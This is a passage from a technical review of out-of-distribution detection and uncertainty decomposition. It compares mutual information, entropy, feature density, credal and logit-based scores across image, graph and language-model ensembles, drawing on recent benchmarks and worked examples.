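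Subtracting mean MI from mean total entropy gives the average entropy of the deep ensemble's members, which is 0.341 on ID images and 0.893 on OOD images. As in Xia and Bouganis's experiment, individual members' predictions were much more uncertain on OOD images. In that experiment MI fell far behind total entropy, but here it kept pace.

On ID images, the singular value ensemble's MI is only about a sixteenth of the deep ensemble's, but their AUROCs are almost the same because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The size of the MI depends partly on how much the members are set to differ at initialisation. In a test on photographs of flowers, raising this difference from 1% to 10% raised MI from 0.039 to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 76.3%. Young's theorem about disagreement left over from initialisation suggests a similar effect, although it covers a much simpler model.

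### A favourable result on ImageNet

The second paper, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), introduces a software library for uncertainty methods and uses it to compare more than twenty of them. Its authors include all three from the 2024 paper on proper scoring rules. The comparison includes a deep ensemble of ten networks, scored by mutual information (MI). For ImageNet, the near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain similar but new classes, and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist and Textures. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over three runs.

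| Method | Networks | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 1 | 78.8% | 80.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Feature density | 1 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| Deep ensemble, MI | 10 | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Credal wrapper | 10 | 80.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.2% |

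In the *probly* benchmark, MI beats the single network by 4.1 points on far OOD images from ImageNet, whereas Xia and Bouganis found that MI did worse than a single network. Yet MI's AUROC on iNaturalist is almost the same in the two experiments, at 81.5% in the *probly* benchmark and 81.97% in Xia and Bouganis's.

The two benchmarks report different results for the single network. On iNaturalist and Textures, its AUROC averages 77.9% in the newer benchmark, while single-network entropy averages 89.2% in the older one. MI scores higher than the first baseline but would score much lower than the second.

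Several differences could account for this. Hofman and colleagues use all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes ID images harder to classify than with 200, and they fine-tune pretrained networks. A single network has no MI, so its figure must come from a different kind of score. The comparison therefore changes both the number of networks and the score, and it can't show which produced the gain.

All ten members of the ImageNet ensemble start from the same pretrained weights and differ only through the randomness of training, whereas the members of a deep ensemble are usually initialised independently. Independently initialised members might disagree more. On CIFAR-10, where the members were trained from scratch, mutual information (MI) again beat the single network, by 2.9 points on near-OOD inputs and 1.6 points on far-OOD inputs.

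On ImageNet, temperature scaling of a single network closes more than half of the gap on far OOD images and does slightly better than the ensemble on near OOD images, so a benefit as large as the ensemble's there doesn't require ten networks. The case for ensembles is stronger for tasks other than detection, and Hofman and colleagues recommend them to anyone who wants one method that performs well across all the tasks they tested.

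The 2026 results do not contradict the earlier finding. Xia and Bouganis compared MI with entropy from the same ensemble and found MI clearly worse. Turkoglu and colleagues made the same comparison on a near OOD pair and found little difference. Hofman and colleagues compared an ensemble scored by MI with a single network. The ensemble can do better in that comparison even if total entropy would have been a better score for it than MI.

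### Other ways to measure disagreement

The problem may be with MI rather than with disagreement in general. Hofman and colleagues used the same trained networks to test two of the alternatives that come from other loss functions.

The variance of the members' probabilities, which satisfies Wimmer and colleagues' shift axiom, detected OOD images with an AUROC 0.8 to 1.0 points lower than MI's on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 to 6.2 points lower on ImageNet. The measure derived from the zero–one loss scored 7 to 10 points lower than MI on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 points lower on ImageNet. It is zero whenever all the members rank the same class first, which they do for most images, whether in-distribution or OOD. Satisfying a better-motivated axiom evidently does not always make a measure a better detector.

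The credal wrapper in the table improves on MI, and it reuses the deep ensemble's trained networks. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member assigns. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all predictions within those limits.

The credal score ignores how many members make each prediction. If five members assign 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to class A, the highest possible entropy is 0.693 and the lowest is 0.325, so the score is 0.368, twice the MI of 0.180. If four members assign 0.99 and one assigns 0.01, the score is 0.637 and the MI is 0.453. In the earlier example, the first set of predictions belongs to an OOD input and the second to an ID input. Both measures wrongly give the ID input the higher score, but the credal score brings the two inputs closer together. It improved on MI by 0.8 to 2.4 points across the four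 columns of the table.

Ensemble members can also be too similar for any of these measures to work. Hofman and colleagues tested an ensemble that saves compute by having ten linear output layers share the rest of the network. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its MI had an AUROC of 50.2% on near OOD images and 49.8% on far ones, about the same as chance. One likely reason is that fitting a linear output layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so all ten layers converge towards similar solutions. On ImageNet, this ensemble reached 68.1% and 73.3%, still below a single network's scores.

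### Disagreement between logits

MI compares probabilities, and the softmax hides differences between large logits. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, therefore measures disagreement before the softmax. The method finds the class that the averaged prediction favours and takes each model's logit for that class, zₘ. (It replaces any negative logit with a tiny positive number.) It then converts the logits into shares and computes a score:

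ηₘ = zₘ / Σⱼ zⱼ,  D = 1 / Σₘ ηₘ².

If all M models have the same logit, D equals M. If one model's logit is much larger than the others, D is close to 1. A low D therefore suggests an OOD input.

Suppose four models give the first of two classes logits of 8, 8, 16 and 16, and all give the second class a logit of 0. Every model then assigns the first class a probability above 0.999, and MI is about 0.0001. Because the models agree confidently, neither MI nor total entropy would flag the input. D is 3.6, noticeably below the 4 that identical logits would give, so logit disagreement can show differences between models that barely appear in their probabilities.

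A little algebra shows what else D responds to. If z̄ is the average logit and s its standard deviation between models, then

D = M / (1 + s²/z̄²).

D depends on the spread of the logits relative to their average. Logits of 10, 10, 12 and 12 give 3.97, while logits of 2, 2, 4 and 4 give 3.6. With the same spread, smaller logits make an input look more suspicious, as they do with the energy score. Some of D's success may therefore come from the size of the logits rather than from disagreement.

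Raina tested D and two related scores on Bayesian neural networks, not on deep ensembles. The tests used a small network trained on handwritten digits and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10. Each was tested on four OOD datasets, with 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD images per test and 500 networks sampled from the approximate posterior. The new scores did markedly better than MI in several tests and equally well in the rest, but they only matched total entropy.

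In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the output layer's weights by 100 when making predictions, to increase the variation between samples. The sampled networks therefore didn't come from the distribution learned in training, and it's unclear how much this affected the comparison with MI.

### Feature density

Another option is to check directly whether an input resembles the training data, instead of measuring disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed this method in the same paper as their five-network demonstration supporting the use of MI. It needs only one network.

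1. Train the network with constraints that encourage it to keep distances: similar inputs should get similar features, and different inputs different ones.
2. Run the training images through it and record their features, z, just before the output layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with mean μ_c and covariance S_c.
4. Score a new input by how improbable its features are under the mixture of these Gaussians:

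score = −log Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c),

where π_c is the share of training images in class c.

The network's softmax entropy is then used separately to measure ambiguity. This separation matters for training data such as DirtyMNIST, where half the digits could be read in more than one way. According to Raina's account of Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment, softmax entropy cannot separate those digits well from pictures of clothing, because the network's predictions are uncertain for both. Feature density can in principle separate them, since an ambiguous digit has plenty of similar examples in the training data. MI can too, and this is the situation that favours it most. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not built around ambiguous images, so separating inputs by total entropy is easier on benchmarks that use them than it would be on noisier data.

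In principle, feature density can also detect out-of-distribution images on which ensemble members confidently agree. An image whose features lie far from those of every class gets a high score, however certain the network is about the label. The method can fail if feature collapse places such an image near a class's features, and the distance-keeping constraints are meant to prevent this.

In the *probly* table, feature density with one network roughly matches MI with ten on CIFAR-10, scoring 89.9% against 90.1% on near OOD images and 93.5% against 92.8% on far ones. Hofman and colleagues recommend feature density when computing time is short. On ImageNet, however, it trails MI by 2.2 points on far OOD images and by 10.2 on near ones, where it also does much worse than an ordinary single network. A plausible reason is that ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much of the feature space that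 a new class similar to them falls inside the region they occupy.

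## Experiments in which members agree on novel inputs

In most of the image benchmarks, ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and MI did badly only in comparison with other scores. In other experiments, the disagreement itself shrank, sometimes to almost nothing, when researchers changed the size of the networks, the number of members, the architecture, the amount of training data or how unfamiliar the inputs were. Total entropy can still flag an input when the members agree on an uncertain prediction, but not when they agree on a confident one.

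### Large networks and little data

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected MI to fall as the training set grows, rise with the number of parameters, and be higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones. The second expectation rests on the idea that a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

They first trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured MI on ordinary test images. More data lowered MI, as expected, when the training set had more than about a thousand images, but raised it when the set was smaller. With large training sets, MI was clearly higher on the images the ensemble misclassified, but with small ones it was about the same whether the ensemble was right or wrong.

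They also varied the width of the networks, using ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers. On handwritten digits, MI fell as the networks grew wider. On CIFAR-10, it was very low for wide networks with few training examples, where they had expected it to peak. This is the "hole" in the paper's title, and an early report of what others now call epistemic collapse, in which measured disagreement shrinks as models grow even though the models still lack knowledge. Results with dropout were broadly similar. Accuracy did not drop for the wide networks, so poor classification does not explain the effect.

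The detection test used photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of MI fell below 50% for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data, which means that MI tended to be higher on CIFAR-10 images than on house numbers. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the result in small networks. MI detected the house numbers well in large networks trained on a lot of data.

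They do not report total entropy on the OOD images, so it is unclear whether the members agreed on confident predictions or uncertain ones. On the digits, average entropy made up most of total entropy, which hints at uncertain predictions, but those were ID images. The training schedule may also have contributed, because every network trained for a fixed number of passes through its data. At a constant batch size, a network with a hundredth of the data therefore took a hundredth of the steps. Networks that have barely moved from their initial, spread-out predictions would agree while uncertain, so undertraining could explain part of the hole.

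### Averaging inside a large network

Kirsch's paper on ensembles of ensembles proposes a mechanism for the effect of size. It considers an ensemble made up of small sub-ensembles, each of which averages K networks. MI measures how much the sub-ensembles disagree. If the networks are independent draws, the variance of a sub-ensemble's prediction is 1/K of a single network's variance, so MI falls roughly in proportion to 1/K once disagreement is small.

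Suppose half of all trained networks would assign a probability of 0.99 to class A and the other half 0.01. With a very large number of sub-ensembles, the quantities in nats are as follows.

| Networks per sub-ensemble | Total entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.551 | 0.142 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.662 | 0.031 |

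Grouping the networks into sub-ensembles doesn't change total entropy, because the average prediction over all the networks stays the same. The sub-ensembles make similar but uncertain predictions, so disagreement falls and average entropy rises by the same amount. Disagreement is usually interpreted as epistemic uncertainty and average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, so on that interpretation epistemic uncertainty has become aleatoric even though nobody has learned anything about the input.

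Kirsch demonstrated the effect with ten sub-ensembles on a toy regression problem. In image classifiers, the AUROC of mutual information (MI) for OOD detection fell as the sub-ensembles grew. Shrinking MI uniformly would not change the AUROC, so MI must have shrunk unevenly or become noisier.

A further hypothesis is that a single large network already does this averaging internally. A wide network sums the contributions of many hidden units, so one can view it as several narrower networks whose outputs are combined. Two wide networks then differ less than two narrow ones for the same reason that two large opinion polls differ less than two small ones. Kirsch found that MI also falls with width in ordinary networks and reported a similar effect in random forests, which average many decision trees. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into sub-models.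 In Young's collapse theorem, members agree for a different reason, because training leads them all to one best prediction.

The internal version differs from a sub-ensemble in a way the table does not show. A sub-ensemble averages probabilities, but a network adds up its units' contributions before the softmax. Suppose four narrow networks have logits in favour of A of 8, 8, 8 and −8. Averaging their probabilities gives A 0.75, with an entropy of 0.562. Averaging their logits gives 4, which is a probability of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.090. If wide networks all combined such parts by adding logits, they would agree confidently, and total entropy would lose most of its signal too. So even if the hypothesis is right, it does not determine whether large networks agree on a confident prediction or an uncertain one.

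### What a handful of members can express

Part of the collapse follows from simple arithmetic. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) asked which combinations of average entropy and MI an ensemble of N members can produce.

Suppose four members are certain of class A and a fifth assigns 10% to class B. The fifth member's entropy is 0.325, so average entropy is 0.325 / 5 = 0.065. The averaged prediction gives B 2%, which makes total entropy 0.098. MI is the difference, 0.033. Average entropy, which counts as aleatoric in the decomposition, is therefore two-thirds of the total uncertainty, even though the only disagreement comes from the fifth member.

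An ensemble of unlimited size could have the same total entropy with zero average entropy. If 2% of its members were certain of B and the rest were certain of A, MI would be the full 0.098. Five members can't split this way, because a single member is 20% of the ensemble. Christensen and colleagues prove that, for two classes and a given total entropy, MI is highest when at most one member is undecided. They conjecture that this also holds for more classes, and their simulations support it.

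The limit tightens as the members become more confident. In the next table, every member but one is certain of A, and the figures are MI as a share of total entropy.

| Last member's probability for B | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 42% |
| 1% | 22% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 23% |

With five members, the dissenter must assign B a probability of about 37% before MI exceeds average entropy. Larger networks usually make more confident predictions, so MI can only be a small part of total entropy for more of their inputs. Adding members loosens this limit. When MI is as large as possible for a given total entropy, average entropy is at most ln 2 / N, which is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 for ten.

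Small ensembles also underestimate MI because the averaged prediction lies closer to the members that went into it than to new ones, so the members' divergence from it is too small. When disagreement is slight, the MI of a five-member ensemble is on average about four-fifths of what it would be with unlimited members. Christensen and colleagues corrected for most of this bias when they compared ensembles of different sizes.

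The experiments used EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, with 4 to 41 million parameters. Each ensemble was trained on seven of the ten classes in either CIFAR-10 or a handwritten-digit dataset, and the other three classes served as OOD inputs. Adding members improved detection and raised MI's share of total entropy. Making the networks larger lowered both the members' average entropy and MI, meaning that members became more confident and agreed more. MI's share fell to about 20% in the largest models, but accuracy and OOD detection still improved with size.

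Average entropy often detected the held-out classes better than MI did. Christensen and colleagues take this as a sign that the two terms are entangled. They describe the geometric limit as one of the contributors to the collapse.

### Why detection can improve during a collapse

As disagreement shrank, detection by MI got worse in Kirsch's experiments but better in the EfficientNet experiments. Enlarging a sub-ensemble, as Kirsch did, only averages more networks of the same kind, whereas a larger EfficientNet can also learn better features, and its predictions on familiar images become more accurate and more uniform across members. If typical MI falls from 0.1 to 0.001 on ID images but only from 0.15 to 0.01 on OOD images, members disagree much less on both, but MI separates the two better than before.

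The results of Fellaji and Pennerath fit this account. Their large networks detected OOD images well when trained on plenty of data and failed when trained on little. A low MI is therefore poor evidence that a detector has failed. The singular value ensemble, for example, had a tiny MI but matched a deep ensemble's AUROC. But a low MI makes thresholds set when MI was higher useless. Someone who set a threshold of 0.05 on the small networks in this example and kept it after switching to large ones would accept nearly every input.

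These results don't show that collapse is harmless. The larger networks might have detected even more novel inputs if their members had kept disagreeing, and these experiments can't separate the benefit of better features from the harm of lost disagreement.

### Graph networks that barely disagree

Architecture can suppress disagreement even in small ensembles of modest networks. In a graph, edges link data points (nodes), as citations link papers. A common kind of graph neural network, the message-passing network, updates each node's features at every layer using those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained five-member ensembles of message-passing networks on eight datasets and compared them with single networks.

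The experiments measured how much more probability the ensemble gave to the correct answers. This gain was roughly 20% in published results on images, but below 1% on graph classification. On regression, it was typically about 5% and at most about 14%.

The clearest failure was on a road network, where the task was to predict traffic speed at places without a sensor. The metric is average log loss, so lower is better.

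| Method | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Same forecast everywhere | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Five-member ensemble | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 |

The ensemble estimated speeds better than the constant forecast, but its predicted uncertainty was so low that its log loss was much worse. The Gaussian process's uncertainty rose away from the sensors, whereas the ensemble's was nearly the same everywhere and sometimes higher at the sensors than away from them. The ensemble's low uncertainty away from the sensors is how confident agreement appears in regression.

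On the classification datasets, the members tended to agree on uncertain predictions. MI rarely exceeded 10% of the maximum possible entropy, while average entropy stayed comparatively large.

Vieira and colleagues also tested a distribution shift on two of the datasets, training on nodes in loosely connected neighbourhoods and testing on nodes in tightly connected ones. Performance dropped sharply (on one dataset, the share of variance explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36), but the ensemble's gain over a single network stayed below 3% on one dataset and below 1% on the other. They conclude that the members agree even where epistemic uncertainty should be higher.

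That conclusion is an inference from the gain, since they did not report the members' disagreement under the shift. The inference is reasonable for classification, but the gain can be small even if the predictions are not nearly identical. If the members' probabilities for the correct label vary by a fraction r around their average, the gain is about r²/2. The probabilities could therefore vary by 14% with a gain of only 1%.

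A single network with the members' averaged weights generally performed worse than a typical member, which suggests that the members had reached different solutions that compute nearly the same function.

### How smoothing limits disagreement

Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to the way graph networks smooth their predictions. Every member fits the training nodes, so the members agree there. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members cannot differ much on the nodes in between.

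To make this exact, they define the energy of a set of predictions z as the sum of squared differences across edges:

E(z) = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)².

Let ρ be an upper limit on the members' average energy, and let E_min be the least energy that any predictions need to fit the training labels. If the members fit those labels exactly, then

total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ,

where the total runs over all nodes and λ measures how firmly the graph ties the unlabelled nodes to the training nodes.

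Suppose three nodes are in a row, and the two end nodes have training labels of 0 and 1. If a member predicts z for the middle node, its energy is z² + (1 − z)², which equals 0.5 + 2(z − 0.5)². So E_min is 0.5 and λ is 2. If the members' average energy is at most 0.52, the variance of their predictions at the middle node is at most 0.01, and the standard deviation is at most 0.1.

Ensemble members can disagree more on poorly connected nodes. When one unlabelled node is attached to a single training node, λ is 1. With a chain of ten unlabelled nodes instead, λ falls to 0.022, so the same spare energy allows about 45 times as much total variance. Disagreement could therefore still mark nodes far from the training nodes along the graph, if the network had spare energy.

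Message passing tends to keep ρ small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because ρ also depends on training. A network needs more energy when neighbouring nodes have different labels, as they do in the dataset with the largest ensemble gain. The bound is an upper limit however the weights are chosen, so it cannot explain why the Bayesian graph network did so much better than the ensemble on the road data. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian network uses more of the spread the bound permits because it samples weights around a solution, whereas each ensemble member settles on a single solution.

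### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Smoothing keeps graph networks in agreement because their predictions follow the training labels nearby. Image networks can instead agree because their predictions move towards the same constant value as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, often saw this movement when they tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly severe shifts. The constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier trained with log loss is the frequency of each class in the training data.

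The proposed explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to patterns like those in the training images. An unfamiliar input produces a weaker response, its features shrink from layer to layer, and the network's constant (bias) terms come to dominate the output.

Kang and colleagues studied individual networks and did not measure MI, but their result implies that an ensemble's MI can fall as inputs become more unusual. Suppose four members have bias terms of zero and, on some input, give class A logits of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Total entropy is 0.693 and MI is 0.307. If a more unusual input shrinks every logit tenfold, total entropy is still 0.693 but MI is only 0.006. Members trained on the same labels revert to the same best guess, so their predictions converge. That guess is uncertain only if the training classes are reasonably balanced. With 99% of the training labels in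 one class, it would be confident.

This drift towards a constant seems to contradict Hein and colleagues' proof that ReLU networks become certain far from the training data. But the proof involves scaling an input up without limit, which makes the features grow, whereas Kang and colleagues changed what the images contained. The drift is also only a tendency, since Hein and colleagues' noise images made ordinary networks almost certain. Where it occurs, it would help to explain why members were mostly unsure about the new classes in Xia and Bouganis's experiment.

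### More data of the familiar kind

A more general objection is that classifiers are unsuited to detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about an input's label from uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution. A classifier learns which of the known labels fits an input best, and this need not help determine whether the input came from that distribution.

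A network's predictions can be uncertain on in-distribution (ID) images and certain on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Many ImageNet photographs are ID but have uncertain labels because they show several objects. Common scores based on a single network's outputs separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Predictions were also as certain on close-ups of striped textures, which are OOD, as on ordinary ID images. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, these output-based scores had an average FPR@95 above 60%.

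Mutual information is meant to avoid false alarms on ambiguous photographs, but it can't detect that striped textures are novel if the ensemble members share a wrong rule that makes them all certain of the same label.

Li and colleagues also make an argument about epistemic uncertainty itself.

1. Epistemic uncertainty concerns which solution is right, given limited data.
2. With unlimited ID data, the posterior over the weights contracts to a point, and this uncertainty disappears.
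3. OOD inputs still exist.
4. So even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would fail to detect them.

In an illustrative experiment, a linear output layer was fitted to features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. A Gaussian approximated the posterior over that layer's weights, and predictions were averaged over it. As the number of training images grew, the Gaussian contracted and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single fitted layer.

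Sampled networks can come to agree confidently on an OOD input because more data narrow the range of logits they produce. Suppose the input has an average logit of 4 in favour of some class, with a variance of 40 across the posterior. By a standard approximation, the averaged probability is about 0.73. If more data cut the variance to 4, the probability rises to 0.92. At a variance of 0.4 it is 0.976, close to the 0.982 that a single network with a logit of 4 would give.

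The conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment uses no deep ensemble, and its score is the highest class probability, not MI. More importantly, step 2 holds only if ID data can identify the right function everywhere, which is possible in D'Angelo and Henning's two-function example but not in Young's two-region problem. A linear layer on fixed features is closer to D'Angelo and Henning's example, because it applies the same few weights to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and ordinary images determine most of those weights.

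A deep network has far more freedom, and only experiments can show whether training on more photographs of cats and dogs would remove an ensemble's disagreement about an X-ray. In Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments, more data improved detection for large networks but led to failure for small ones. This is consistent with the idea that small networks have too little freedom left to disagree once the data are plentiful.

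### Comparing an input with the training data

If agreement about a label is weak evidence of an input's origin, an obvious alternative is to look for similar training examples directly. Feature density does this, as does the method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026). They designed it to avoid disastrous mistakes, not as a response to Li and colleagues, but it responds to a lack of nearby data even when a classifier is certain.

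It uses one trained network and builds a credal set in four steps.

1. Compute the features of the new input and of every training example.
2. Give each training example a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as its features get further from the input's.
3. Add up the weights to get the total evidence e, and let p̂ be the share of that evidence in each class.
4. Keep every prediction p for which KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e,

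where α, between 0 and 1, sets how implausible a prediction must be to drop out. The less evidence there is, the more predictions remain.

When all the nearby examples belong to class A, the lowest plausible probability for A is α^(1/e). With α at 0.1, that is 0.977 if the evidence e is 100, 0.79 if it is 10 and 0.1 if it is 1. Every member of an ensemble might assign 0.99 to A in all three cases, so MI would be zero in each, but the width of the credal set would differ.

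More in-distribution data does not necessarily worsen a score based on the amount of training evidence at each input. Doubling the training set roughly doubles the evidence everywhere, so inputs far from the data still rank below familiar ones. Disagreement between networks may not preserve this ranking, because each new example can constrain the networks' predictions on all inputs at once.

Distances between features still depend on what the network learned. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features largely overlapped, and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. The credal method would presumably find plenty of evidence near such a dog, because the cats in the training data have similar features.

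Even when the features contain the difference, it may be unclear which of them a detector should use. In experiments on ImageNet, keeping only the directions that best separated ID images from one OOD dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, and choosing them in advance requires examples of the OOD inputs.

Density has a related weakness. The best detector would compare an input's OOD and ID probabilities, but a model of the training data gives only the ID probability. Li and colleagues took a Gaussian model of ImageNet features and gradually replaced its measured covariance with a generic one, to make it fit the training data less well. OOD detection steadily improved as the fit got worse.

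## Tests of whether the two estimates can be told apart

In several of these experiments, average entropy, which is meant to measure noise, detected unfamiliar inputs better than MI did. Some researchers have therefore tested directly whether the two quantities measure different things.

The test needs a separate target for each estimate, with OOD status as a proxy for missing knowledge and disagreement among people who labelled the same input as a proxy for noise. If, as is usually assumed, MI measures missing knowledge and average entropy measures noise, MI should be better at detecting OOD inputs, and average entropy should be better at predicting where annotators disagree. The two scores should also be no more correlated than novelty and noise themselves are.

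### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained each method for 50 further passes through the data. They measured noise as the entropy of the labels that several annotators gave each image in a relabelled set of ImageNet photographs. For OOD inputs, they used ImageNet photographs with blur and similar damage, at a severity that lowered accuracy by 27%.

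Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, produce a spread of predictions, so the decomposition can be applied to them. For these methods, Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between average entropy and MI, which is 1 when the two scores rank the images identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

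Neither score beat the other on the target it was meant for. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), whose first author also worked on the benchmark, reports that average entropy detected the damaged images about as well as MI did, and that MI predicted annotator disagreement about as well as average entropy did. The best detection scores often did not measure disagreement. The best detector among the twelve methods was a network with several output layers, but it did only as well as an ordinary single network when Mucsányi and colleagues scored it with the terms of the decomposition.

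The detection half of this test has a weakness, because blur removes information from a photograph as well as making it unlike the training data. People would also find the blurred photograph harder to label, so average entropy should rise even if it measured only noise. Photographs of new classes avoid this problem, and Xia and Bouganis found that average entropy detected them clearly better than MI did. So two scores from one ensemble can perform very differently as detectors, and a high correlation would not make them interchangeable.

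### From simulated shapes to lung scans

*ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on segmentation, where a network labels each pixel of an image instead of the whole image. The test used three sources of data.

- The toy data were 3D images of spheres and cubes. Blurred borders and three simulated annotators supplied the noise, and changes in colour, shape and position supplied the novelty.
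- The lung data were CT scans of nodules that four annotators had outlined. The networks trained on textured nodules and met non-textured ones as OOD inputs, or trained on benign nodules and met malignant ones.
- The street data were scenes from a video game, with real street photographs as OOD inputs. To add noise, the team randomly swapped some labels, such as "car", for a second version of the same class, with a probability of one in three.

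In the table, "noise scores" are scores that in theory measure aleatoric uncertainty, and "knowledge scores" are scores that in theory measure epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble, the noise score is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the knowledge score is mutual information (MI).

| Question | Answer in theory | Toy | Lung | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do noise scores match the label noise? | Yes | Yes | Partially | Partially |
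| Do knowledge scores match the label noise? | No | No | Often | No |
| Do knowledge scores detect the shift? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do noise scores detect the shift? | No | Depends on the noise in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

Knowledge scores detected the shift on every dataset and outperformed both the noise scores and total entropy. Their advantage grew with the amount of ambiguity in the familiar data, as expected if MI helps by giving low scores to ambiguous familiar inputs. These results support MI more than the ImageNet results do.

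The separation failed mainly on the lung scans, where knowledge scores often matched the annotators' disagreement. Kahl and colleagues note that the annotators mostly disagreed at the borders of nodules. Networks that draw a border in slightly different places disagree there too, so both scores peak on the same pixels.

These answers pool five prediction methods, only one of which is a five-member ensemble. Another learns to generate alternative outlines, so Kahl and colleagues counted its MI as a noise score. Results also depended heavily on how they combined pixel scores into one score per image. For example, in images with a single object, a plain sum mostly measured the object's size.

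*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) also criticizes *ValUES* for testing models of noise and models of missing knowledge only separately. It further argues that random label swaps imitate real ambiguity poorly, because a simple hand-written rule could reproduce them perfectly. The success on street scenes may therefore be weak evidence of success with natural ambiguity.

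### Questions with several right answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) examined the same question in language models. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B as the ensemble. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, these models differ in architecture and developer. The researchers sampled answers from each model and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" counted as one class.

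Their target was missing knowledge rather than OOD status. They defined missing knowledge as KL(p*‖p), the divergence of the model's answer probabilities p from a reference distribution p*. To estimate p*, they counted how often each answer appears in Wikipedia with the subject of the question. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", Elsa had 188 mentions and Anna had 91, so their probabilities under p* were 0.67 and 0.33.

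The next table shows concordance, the probability that a score correctly orders two questions by their true divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance level. TriviaQA has one right answer per question, while many questions in the other two datasets have several.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI, three base models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| MI, three instruction-tuned models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
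| Entropy of one model's answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |

Tomov and colleagues explain the good results on TriviaQA with a short proof. If only one answer is right, KL(p*‖p) reduces to −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. A high MI forces total entropy to be high, so no answer, including the right one, has a probability near 1, and the divergence must be substantial.

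This link disappears when a question has several right answers. For example, one question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and p* is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. If each of the three models gives a different component a probability of 1, MI is ln 3, or 1.099, the highest possible value for three models. But the average prediction is one-third for each component, so its divergence from p* is below 0.01. If all three models give heat 0.98 and the other two components 0.01 each, MI is zero and the divergence is 1.91. On the most ambiguous questions, higher scores even tended to go with smaller errors, because spread-out predictions were more accurate there.

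The fire triangle example also shows a problem with the target. The question asks for one component, so a model that always answers "heat" is always right, yet its error under the target is large. When every model names a different component, each model has the wrong distribution. MI reflects this, but the target measures only the error of their average, in which the individual errors happen to cancel. The near-chance results show that MI cannot predict the error of an averaged answer when the amount of ambiguity is unknown, but they do not test whether MI can flag an unfamiliar question.

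Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach Wikipedia's frequencies with unlimited data. But their reference distributions changed little when they used other text collections.

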